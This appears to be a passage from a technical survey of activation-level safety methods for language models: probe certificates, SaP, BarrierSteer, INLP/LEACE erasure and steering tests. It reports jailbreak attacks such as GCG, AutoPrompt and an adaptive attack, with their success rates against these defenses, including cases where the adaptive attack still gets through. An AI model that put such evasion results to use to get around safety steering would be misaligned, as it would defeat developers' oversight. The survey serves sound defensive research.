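The impossibility result doesn't carry over directly. If g is a score between 0 and 1, it can't get worse without limit, and a certificate always exists, though it may be as useless as a function that assigns every activation a harm score of 1. In practice, e must be small enough to leave a usable limit, and reading several tokens or layers might reduce e. The argument about identical representations doesn't apply to a monitor that reads the finished text, because that monitor has information the probe lacks.

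### Checking a set of states instead of one

Even when a certificate is suitable, checking it at a single point can miss danger nearby. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in a simulated drone carrying a hanging load through a gate. The drone's sensors are imprecise, so its true state could be anywhere in a small region around the estimate. A point check evaluates the certificate only at the estimate, while the paper's set check passes the whole region through the encoder and uses the lowest safety value the resulting set could contain.

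Across 3,324 evaluations, the point check gave a safe result 1,612 times and the set check 1,477 times. The point check's other 135 safe results were false according to the set check. They make up 4.1 percent of all evaluations and about 8 percent of the point check's safe results. The drone passed through the gate in all five test scenarios with the set check and in one with the point check.

A fixed margin worked in only two of the five. The difference between the two checks was on average 12 times larger for vertical clearance than for the load's swing, so the same margin was too small for clearance and larger than necessary for swing. A single e for several kinds of harmful text could have the same problem.

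This system is not a language model, and Wu and colleagues have no formal guarantee even for the physical drone, because the errors in their learned model exceed the margins. The source of uncertainty also differs. A developer can read a language model's activations exactly, so the set to check would consist of contexts and continuations, which nobody can enclose in a small box around an estimate.

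### SaP's polytope and approximate projection

Two recent methods for language models replace LiSeCo's single linear probe with more flexible regions. SaP, short for Safety Polytope, comes from Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. It first passes the activation through a small network layer, the concept encoder, which produces 16,384 features that are zero or positive. It then places K linear limits on the features:

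v_k · features(h) ≤ c_k for k = 1, …, K

Each limit is a flat boundary in feature space, and together the limits enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides. An activation is acceptable only if it satisfies all the limits.

For their defense tests, Chen and colleagues recorded the activation for every token of a reply and gave each one the label of the whole reply. The classifier therefore learns to predict from a partial reply how the whole reply will turn out, which should bring it closer to g than labeling only the last token of a finished text would, although it still learns from unedited replies.

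Ideally, SaP would replace an unacceptable activation with the nearest acceptable one. The concept encoder makes that problem too complicated for LiSeCo's short formula, so SaP takes 100 gradient steps to reduce

distance from the original activation + λ × total violation of the limits

For two of the three models, another term pushes the activation deeper into the region. The projection is only approximate, because the best trade-off between distance and violation may leave some violation, and 100 steps may not reach that trade-off. SaP therefore doesn't guarantee that even the probe constraint is met.

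It nevertheless blocked most attacks. Across nine attacks designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 12.92 to 0.26 percent for Llama2-7B and from 55.77 to 3.25 percent for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2-1.5B, it fell from 27.57 to 11.81 percent. Most of that remaining average came from Adaptive Attack, which always succeeded, while the other eight attacks each succeeded less than 1.5 percent of the time.

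Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary neural classifier with about as many parameters and used it in the same steering procedure. The table gives results for Llama2-7B, in percent. GCG and AutoPrompt are attacks that search for strings of tokens that make the model comply.

| Method | Classifier accuracy | GCG success | AutoPrompt success | Adaptive Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 30.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |
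| Ordinary classifier | 97.3 | 27.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| SaP | 91.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The ordinary classifier was more accurate but protected much less against GCG and AutoPrompt. On Ministral, where it was also more accurate, AutoPrompt succeeded 74.3 percent of the time with the classifier's steering, compared with 48.3 percent with no defense. So accuracy on unedited activations was a poor predictor of the effect of an edit.

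The polytope's geometry, which Chen and colleagues credit for SaP's advantage, may explain part of it. But on Llama, a polytope without the concept encoder did about as badly as the ordinary classifier, with a GCG success rate of 26.5 percent. The ordinary classifier's gradients may also have been poorly suited to a steering procedure designed around SaP. The comparison strongly supports the conclusion that accuracy isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about what else is needed.

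Low attack success also doesn't mean that the replies were good. Chen and colleagues report that SaP can make Ministral produce incoherent text under many attacks. A judge of harmfulness would presumably accept such text, as it would LiSeCo's garbled continuation for Mistral. Ordinary benchmarks provide little evidence about the replies under attack, because their prompts aren't attacks. On those benchmarks, SaP did no visible damage to Ministral, and the model's average on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by a language model, rose from 7.26 to 8.33.

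Chen and colleagues also tried using the polytope only as a detector, outputting "Sorry" whenever it flagged a token. On Ministral, this cut Adaptive Attack's success rate to zero, compared with 14 percent for steering. But it also cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.4 to 28.5 percent, while steering left it at 63.3.

### BarrierSteer's condition and its assumptions

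BarrierSteer, from Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, borrows control barrier functions from control theory. A barrier b is a learned classifier whose score is zero or higher for activations it rates as safe. BarrierSteer treats the activations of successive tokens as a moving point and limits how fast b can fall. If u is the change from one token's activation to the next, the condition is

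∇b(h) · u + k × b(h) ≥ 0

The first term estimates how much b changes during the step, and k sets the strength of the steering. With k = 0.1 and b = 2, b may fall by at most 0.2. The permitted fall is smaller nearer the boundary. If b is −2, it must rise by at least 0.2. When an activation is on the unsafe side, BarrierSteer chooses the u that satisfies this condition and is closest to the change the model would otherwise have made. It computes this u with a short formula, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 191 for SaP.

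By default, BarrierSteer trains four barriers and combines them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κb_1(h)) + … + e^(−κb_4(h)))

B is never higher than the smallest of the four, so B ≥ 0 implies that all four are satisfied. This one-sided condition holds everywhere, and it is easy to prove because both sides are known formulas. The rest of the language model and the judge have no such formula.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under two local assumptions, the condition keeps a safe activation safe and makes any violation shrink. The first is that the barriers are smooth, which their design ensures. The second is that the difference between two successive activations closely approximates the activation's movement over one step. In a physical system, a short enough time step makes that kind of approximation accurate. The second assumption is harder to accept for tokens, because the step from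 one to the next can't be shortened and the activations of a comma and the noun after it may be far apart.

Even under these assumptions, the theorem only guarantees that one step shrinks a violation to at most e^(−k) times its size. With k = 0.1, about 90 percent of the violation may remain. Tran and colleagues confirm that an edited activation may still be outside the safe region after one step, whereas LiSeCo's edit always puts the activation inside its region.

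They also state that the guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, and that the method gives no worst-case guarantee, because later layers can still produce unsafe text from an activation that the classifier rates as safe.

### How BarrierSteer performed

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviors and tested them on 80 others. The table shows attack success in percent. "Standard" is the average over nine attack methods that also supplied the training data. "Adaptive" is an attack that searches for prompts while the defense is running, and the barriers had not been trained on it.

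| Model | Standard: no defense | Standard: SaP | Standard: BarrierSteer | Adaptive: no defense | Adaptive: SaP | Adaptive: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 63.3 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the standard attacks on all four models. SaP did worse in these tests than in its own paper, which Tran and colleagues attribute to their stricter separation of training and test behaviors.

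The text gives a steering strength of k = 0.01 for the main results, but according to the appendix, the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match k = 0.1, and only Qwen's match 0.01. The difference is large for Ministral, where the adaptive attack succeeded 61.3 percent of the time at 0.01.

In another test on Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same learned barrier to decide when to intervene but replaced BarrierSteer's edit with a simpler one. Standard attack success was 18.2 percent when they added a fixed vector and 12.5 percent when they removed a fixed direction, compared with 0.0 percent with BarrierSteer's own edit. Because the barrier was the same in each case, almost all of the difference came from the edit.

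The adaptive results were also weakest on Gemma. The 53 percent is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 23 points. Removing a fixed direction at every step, without any barrier, did better at 32 percent, but it lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems from 74 to 50 percent.

The adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma between 53 and 73 percent of the time at every strength from 0.01 to 1.0, with no clear downward trend as steering got stronger. The standard attacks never succeeded at any of these strengths, so a developer who had tested only those would have concluded that the barrier matched the behavioral constraint almost perfectly.

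The success rates alone don't explain why the adaptive attack worked. BarrierSteer's edit can stop short of the safe region, so one would have to record the barrier's score after each edit and compare it with the judge's verdict on the reply. If the score was still negative during a successful attack, the edit may have been too weak. If the scores were positive throughout and the reply was still harmful, the attacker has found a counterexample to the one-sided condition, and a stronger edit toward the same region is unlikely to help.

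## Removing what the probe reads and measuring behavior

An edit toward a region can control the output only if the model uses the information that defines the region. We can check this by deleting that information from the activations, running the remaining layers, and seeing whether the output changes. The refusal probe from the LessWrong audit passed a simple version of this test that deleted only one direction. But the same information may lie along other directions too, and the more of them we delete, the harder it is to tell what caused a change.

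Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the best-known procedure for removing what a probe reads and then measuring behavior in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They tested it on BERT, an early transformer that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

### Deleting a property step by step

For a yes-or-no property, the procedure starts by training a linear probe with weights w. It then subtracts from every activation its component along w:

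h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) × w

Now w · h′ = 0 for every text, so the probe gives every text the same score. The vectors with w · h = 0 make up the probe's null space, and the subtraction projects h onto it. Unlike LiSeCo's edit, which also changes h along w, the projection removes the component along w from every activation, whether or not the text had the property.

One projection is often not enough. In the toy case with two copies of the toxicity signal, projecting away *a* defeats the first probe, but a new probe trained on the edited activations can read *b*. Elazar and colleagues use iterative null-space projection (INLP). They train a new probe on the edited activations, project again, and repeat until the latest probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. A probe for a property with many values has one weight vector per value, so each round removes many directions.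 For 12 parts of speech, 22 rounds removed 264 directions.

The edited activations then go through the rest of the model. In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues edited the activations from BERT's last layer, so only the step that turns an activation into a word prediction remained. They compared BERT's word-prediction accuracy before and after the edit.

Any large edit might hurt accuracy, so the experiment includes a control that removes the same number of random directions. If the control lowers accuracy just as much, the experiment gives no evidence that the property matters.

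A second control restores the removed label by attaching a short vector that encodes the correct label to each edited activation, then retraining the output step to use it. Elazar and colleagues call this a test of selectivity, a word that Hewitt and Liang used for the gap between real and random tags. If accuracy recovers, this suggests that the missing label is enough to explain the damage, but the label may also help the retrained step make up for other lost information. Retraining with the label adds 3 to 4 points even when nothing is missing, so full recovery should bring accuracy to about 97 or 98 percent.

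### What BERT predicted without the information

In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94.1 percent on the text for the first three properties and 94.0 percent on the text for the others. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With label given back |
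|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could tell whether a word ended a phrase far more accurately than chance, yet deleting that information did not hurt performance. Deleting coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), however, lowered performance by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by less than 5. Supplying the part-of-speech label restored performance completely.

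Removing dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, caused the largest drop in the table and left BERT almost unable to predict words. This result is the least informative in the table because the removal took out 738 directions, some of them overlapping, from activations with only 768 numbers. Removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage, and giving the label back repaired only part of the original drop.

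Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the damage from removing the property. Six cases are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase markers are enough to show that a probe can decode a property well even when the model doesn't use it.

Elazar and colleagues also looked at which predictions changed when BERT had to fill in a hidden word. After they removed information about coarse part of speech, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners (words like "the"), but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. In their examples, "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". We'd expect these errors from a model that has lost information about which kind of word belongs in the gap, so they support the conclusion better than the overall drop does. The equivalent for a safety probe would be to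 read the replies that changed instead of only counting them.

The results also depended on the layer. When the word was hidden, removing phrase ends did the most damage at layer 6, so BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer. Later layers can rebuild what an edit removed. When the word was visible and Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal.

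### Damage to correlated features

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that removing a property can change a model's output even if the model never used that property. This happens when the property is correlated in the data with one the model does use. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from activations with two numbers, p for profession and g for gender, and it reads only p. If the two are correlated in the training examples, a gender probe will probably put some weight on p as well, so removing what the probe reads can also alter p. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe can use p even when g alone separates the genders perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that keep the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, since a little weight on p can increase that distance.

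Say the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it away replaces p with

p − 0.6 × (0.6p + 0.8g) = 0.64p − 0.48g

The profession classifier now depends on gender, which it did not use before. For someone with p = 1 and g = 2, its input changes from 1 to −0.32, and the prediction flips. A researcher using amnesic probing would take the flip as evidence that the classifier had been using gender.

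Kumar and colleagues then tested this on classifiers they knew did not use the property being removed. As Ravichander and colleagues did with tense, they trained each classifier only on examples in which the property had a single value. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property to remove was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". The classifier had no reason to use negation and stayed frozen throughout, so removing negation should have had no effect. Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60 percent accuracy.

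Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the property to remove was sentence length. At a correlation level of 0.8, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points at the removal round where accuracy began to drop. The shift was smaller before the removal, so the removal had made the classifier more dependent on length.

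The random control wouldn't catch this error, because random directions mostly miss the correlated feature. Giving the label back would catch some of it. In the profession example, the gender label can restore accuracy only as far as gender predicts profession, so incomplete recovery is a warning of the error. If the property and the task are almost perfectly correlated, though, accuracy will recover despite the error.

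Safety properties tend to be correlated with other features, which a removal method may delete too. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and subject, so removing "harmfulness" could easily delete some of the model's knowledge of chemistry. Its replies to chemistry questions could then change whether or not the model uses harmfulness. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing a removal method on a model that doesn't use the property. This is a good check where it's possible, but it is hard to see how to build a large language model that is certain to ignore harmfulness.

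### LEACE and the smallest linear removal

INLP causes some of its damage by removing too many directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) derives the smallest change a removal can make and still defeat every linear probe.

Belrose and colleagues use the idea of guardedness. Activations guard a property against a class of classifiers if no classifier in the class predicts the property better than one that ignores the activations. They prove that, for linear classifiers, this holds exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the property.

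One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. With the usual (convex) measures of error, variation around that average can only increase the error. So no linear classifier can do better than it would if every activation were replaced by its class average. When the class averages are equal, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the classifier cannot tell the classes apart.

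The LEACE formula makes the averages coincide:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that still vary together with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no property, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − s(h) × δ, where s(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

with δ as the difference between the two class averages and Σ as the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together. The average of s(h) differs by exactly 1 between the classes, so subtracting s(h) × δ closes the gap of δ between their averages. LEACE therefore measures the activation along one direction, Σ⁻¹δ, and moves it along another, δ. Among all edits that multiply h by a matrix and add a constant, no other edit that guards the property changes the activations less on average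 (in squared distance).

In Belrose and colleagues' experiments on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE reduced the number of independent dimensions by 17, compared with 360 for INLP. Even after INLP, a probe could still do better than guessing. INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. If we trust the smaller edit, an experimenter using only INLP would have identified the wrong layer.

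The objection about correlated features also applies to LEACE. LEACE makes the class averages equal, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the property and every number in the activation. If the profession number p is correlated with gender, LEACE has to change p too, and this changes the input to a classifier that reads only p. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines embeddings, vectors that several tasks share, after a LEACE removal. It reports that removing an attribute everywhere harms linear classifiers and comparisons between task groups.

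### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments. Mean Projection is a simpler method. For each class, it removes the direction from the average of the other classes to the average of that class. The table gives word accuracy in percent after each removal, with the matching random control in parentheses. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

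| Removal method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not reproduce the clear effect that the original study found for fine part of speech, where the result was 12.3 percent after targeted removal and 56.5 percent after random removal. They attribute the difference largely to chance in how INLP trains its probes, which affects how many rounds it needs.

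The newer methods removed at most 45 directions instead of up to 779, and removing that many random directions barely reduced accuracy. Removing the directions the methods selected still reduced accuracy in every case, by 4 to 29 points. So BERT's last step does seem to use dependency labels, though removing them reduced accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, compared with the original 87. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to nearly 97 percent with both newer methods, but with INLP it reached only 87 percent for dependency labels.

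These results come from single runs on one old model, although the differences are large and other runs looked similar. They don't cover phrase markers because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't get the data. The criticism of INLP applies less to the original result for those markers, because INLP removed only 22 to 36 directions there and doing so caused no damage.

Because LEACE edits are small, Belrose and colleagues could also remove part of speech from every layer at once. They fit each layer's edit on activations that already include the edits to earlier layers, since independently fitted edits may fail once the activations change. In Llama 7B, this raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

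For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits. Predicting from token frequencies alone would have given a loss of 2.66 bits. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequencies, so some of the increase probably comes from activations that the later layers can't process properly. Random removal gave a loss of 0.66 bits, so it didn't reveal this problem.

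### Information that linear removal leaves behind

Erasure can also remove too little. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and harmful texts produce either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), while harmless ones produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both class averages are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing and no linear probe can beat guessing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one, and a later layer can easily compute something like this product.

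Even the last step of a language model can recover such information. Earlier work, including *Amnesic Probing*, assumed that it couldn't, because the scores for the possible words are linear functions of the activation. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) pointed out that the model then chooses a word by comparing the scores, which isn't a linear operation. With one word for each of the four corners in the example, the model can always choose the word for the correct corner, and that word reveals whether the text was harmful. They also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a choice between only two outputs can't reveal a yes-or-no property in this way.

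Removing nonlinear information is much harder. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from word vectors by training removals against several kinds of nonlinear classifier. Removals often worked against the classifier they were built for. With one type, accuracy fell to 59 percent on average. But a classifier of the same type with different settings still reached 98 percent, and a small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 percent whichever removal they had used. Guardedness is always relative to a class of classifiers, so a report that a property "is gone" should specify which class failed to find it.

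A badly trained classifier may also miss information that is still in the activations. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that compressing the activations before training the classifiers often let them recover information they had previously missed. The earlier removals had looked successful mainly because the classifiers were hard to train.

Another gap can appear when the data fall into groups, because LEACE equalizes the classes' overall averages but not necessarily their averages within each group. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, embeddings passed both audits after LEACE was applied, yet a classifier could still predict the attribute within task groups with an AUROC of 0.771. A harmfulness removal fitted on a mixture of medical, legal and programming requests could leave the same kind of gap, so it makes sense to retrain the probe on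 each subject separately.

The strongest evidence that networks can rebuild a removed property comes from outside language models. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used a linear eraser to remove information about the spatial extent of galaxies from every token after the model's first block. Within one attention step, a linear probe could read the property almost as well as before.

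This objection has two replies. Belrose and colleagues argue that networks seem to store features mostly in linear form, so linear removal may often be enough in practice. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) points out that the aim is to learn what an existing model uses. A new classifier's ability to recover the property doesn't show that the model recovers it too.

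Information left after removal mainly weakens null results, where behavior didn't change. If behavior did change, and correlated features can't account for it, leftover information usually means that the true effect is larger. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore reports its performance drops in pretrained models as lower bounds, since newly trained probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 settings with those models. The paper's title refers to the related problem with null results. Deleting one direction can't show that a model doesn't need a property, because a refitted probe may find that property elsewhere.

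### Measuring completeness and selectivity

An edit can remove too little or too much, and it helps to measure these two failures separately. Canby and colleagues do this with validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit. In the validation data, the target property is independent of the other property they track, so a validation probe is less likely to confuse the two.

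Completeness is how fully the edit changed the target property. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give all k possible values the same probability. The score is

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) × distance(probe's probabilities, equal probabilities)

where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Selectivity, which Canby and colleagues use in Elazar and colleagues' sense of the word, is how little the validation probe's output changes for properties that the edit should have left alone. Both range from 0 to 1. Their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low, gives the edit's reliability.

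The test case was BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the property to preserve was the number of the distracting noun ("keys"). These are results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
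| INLP | Removes the subject's number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| AlterRep | Switches it, using INLP's probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches it, using a nonlinear probe's gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With two possible values, a completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of them a probability of about 83 percent on average. By this measure, INLP removed rather little. The other removal method in the study did slightly worse, and at almost every layer both were less reliable than the methods that switch the value.

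Removal may still work. Canby and colleagues note that every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without one. Their confidence after a removal might be an error on unfamiliar input. Switching the number, by contrast, corresponds to a real sentence, such as one with "boys" in place of "boy".

A score of 1.00 means only that another probe reads the switch as successful, which is no evidence about the output. Canby and colleagues therefore also measured BERT's choices, and at most settings AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on the task, with some exceptions at high strengths. This supports the measures, though the evidence comes from a single task with two simple properties.

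In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) apply the same two measures to Llama-3-8B. They warn that a probe's boundary may not match how the model uses a property, so they take the direction of their edits from the model's own word scores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into many separate components. It likewise reports that the features best aligned with a probe need not be the ones the model uses.

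### What each outcome supports

If removal changes behavior no more than the random control does, and freshly trained probes also fail to find the property, this is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use the property at that layer on those inputs. The phrase markers at BERT's last layer are an example. The conclusion covers only the layer tested, as the layer 6 result shows.

For an enforcement method, it matters whether the experimenter removed the whole property or only the direction that the probe constrains. In the toy case, removing *a* alone has no effect. This doesn't show that the model ignores toxicity information, since it uses *b*. But a developer can correctly predict from this result that an edit to *a* will fail, so they should run the single-direction test too.

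A null result from removal can't show that a much larger edit along w would also do nothing. Removal moves an activation's coordinate along w to zero or to an average, which is usually within the range that ordinary texts produce. Suppose the coordinate normally lies between −2 and 2, and a later layer reacts only when it passes 5. Removal then changes nothing, but an edit that pushes the coordinate to 10 may change the output a great deal. Some of RAPTOR's edits were far longer than that.

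Conversely, a direction can give strong control without containing all of the relevant information. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a vector along one direction reliably changed the language a model wrote in, but removing that direction didn't erase all of the information about the language's identity.

If removal changes behavior, and the controls and a check for correlated features rule out other explanations, the model probably uses what was removed. But keeping activations in the allowed region may still not satisfy the behavioral constraint. In the second row of the earlier two-number example, the output's raw score depends on the probe's coordinate with a weight of 0.1. Changing that coordinate from 3 to 0 lowers the raw score from 3.3 to 3.0, which a large enough experiment would detect. Yet when the developer enforces a probe score of 0.01, the probability of a bad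 output is still 0.93.

Removing what the probe reads can even make the behavior worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training at which a language model did worse than chance on a test with repeated names. A linear direction in its activations distinguished repeated names from new ones, and the experimenters suspected that it caused the errors. If it did, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290 when they subtracted the direction once and to 0.230 when they subtracted four times as much. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect, so the model was evidently sensitive to this one. A developer who enforced a limit along the direction because of that sensitivity would have made the behavior worse.

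## Moving activations along the probe's direction and measuring behavior

In a steering experiment, researchers move activations along the probe's direction by several amounts and measure how the output changes. This shows the effect of large shifts, which removing the direction can't show. Researchers often find that the direction that best detects a property works poorly for changing it.

### Running a steering test

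The experimenter chooses a direction v of length 1, a layer and several strengths, then lets the model write with

h′ = h + a × ‖h‖ × v

from the last token of the prompt onward. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use this form. The factor ‖h‖ makes the strength a a fraction of the activation's own length, and lengths differ enormously between models. At the layers they studied, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Adding a vector of length 10 would overwhelm the first model and make almost no difference to the last.

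A real effect should normally grow with the steering strength until the text becomes incoherent, and should often reverse when the strength changes sign. If the experimenter tries many layers and strengths, one combination will probably look good by chance, so it is best to choose the setting on one set of prompts and report results on another.

Each control rules out a different explanation. A random direction of the same length shows what any push of that size does, but it is an easy control to beat because random directions mostly miss the directions the model uses. A direction for an unrelated property is a harder test. Moving along a direction orthogonal to w leaves a linear probe's score unchanged, so if this changes behavior as much as moving along w does, something other than the probe's score explains the effect. The experimenter can also apply the same push at a different layer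 from the one where the probe was trained. If it works equally well there, the effect isn't specific to the probe's layer.

The experimenter should record the probe's score, the behavior and the coherence of the text separately. If the score moves and the behavior doesn't, an enforcement method could satisfy the probe constraint without improving the behavior. If the behavior changes only at strengths where the text becomes incoherent, the intervention has probably damaged the model in general. If nothing changes under any direction, the intervention may have been too weak. Including a direction already known to change some behavior at that layer helps to check for this.

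### Why a good detector can be a poor control

A classifier has to separate two groups of activations, so the best direction depends on the noise as well as on the difference between the groups. As in LEACE, δ is the difference between the two class averages, while Σ here is the covariance matrix within each class. The direction that separates the classes best is then approximately

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and a logistic-regression probe approaches the same direction given enough data.

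Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with variance 1 and with a covariance of 0.9, so they mostly rise and fall together. Harmful texts average 1 higher than harmless ones on the first number and 0.5 higher on the second:

Σ = ((1, 0.9), (0.9, 1)) and δ = (1, 0.5)

Σ⁻¹δ = (1/0.19) × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.9 × 1) = (2.89, −2.11)

The probe gives the second number a negative weight, even though that number is higher for harmful texts. This helps it classify because most of the variation in the two numbers is shared and unrelated to harm, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of it. The subtraction also removes some of the signal, but classification still improves. With normally distributed classes, the AUROC is 0.83 along Σ⁻¹δ, compared with 0.73 along δ.

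The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

(1 × 2.89 − 0.5 × 2.11) / (1.118 × 3.58) = 0.46

That is an angle of about 63 degrees.

Now suppose a developer uses this probe for enforcement. If the average harmless activation is at (0, 0), the average harmful one is at (1, 0.5). The shortest edit that gives the harmful activation the same probe score as the harmless one moves it to (0.58, 0.80). But this moves the first number less than halfway to its harmless value, and moves the second further away from its harmless value.

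The edit's effect on the output depends on what the later layers respond to. It achieves 21 percent of the full change (the square of the cosine) if they respond only to movement along the line between the two averages, but makes the output worse if they respond only to the second number.

The probe's weights, w, specify how to combine an activation's numbers into a guess about its class, while δ describes how activations of the two classes differ. LiSeCo uses w both to measure an activation and to move it, whereas LEACE uses a separate direction for each. Moving along δ isn't always right, because δ also includes any differences between the classes in topic, length or style.

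### From one direction to the other

Sadeghi and Becker tested this explanation with a series of directions that runs from one end to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction discounts correlated noise heavily, and as λ grows it approaches δ. They tried 13 values of λ, plus δ itself, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The properties were whether an answer to a factual question is true and whether a review is positive. A direction could look more effective just by disturbing the model more, so they compared all directions at strengths that caused equal changes in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

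The best detectors had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, and in every model and for both properties they lay toward the noise-discounting end. δ itself had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, but the directions that steered best lay much closer to it. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21 percent as much as δ did in Llama, 25 percent in Qwen and 64 percent in Gemma. In a repeat of the test at ten depths in each model, steering favored the δ side in 59 of 60 combinations of model, property and depth.

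The cosine between the noise-discounting directions and δ ranged from 0.25 to 0.46. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of the push along δ has any effect, and so predicted relative effects of 38, 33 and 33 percent for truthfulness. The predictions are reasonable for Llama and Qwen, but the one for Gemma is half the measured value. In Gemma, δ contained a large component that helped with neither detection nor steering.

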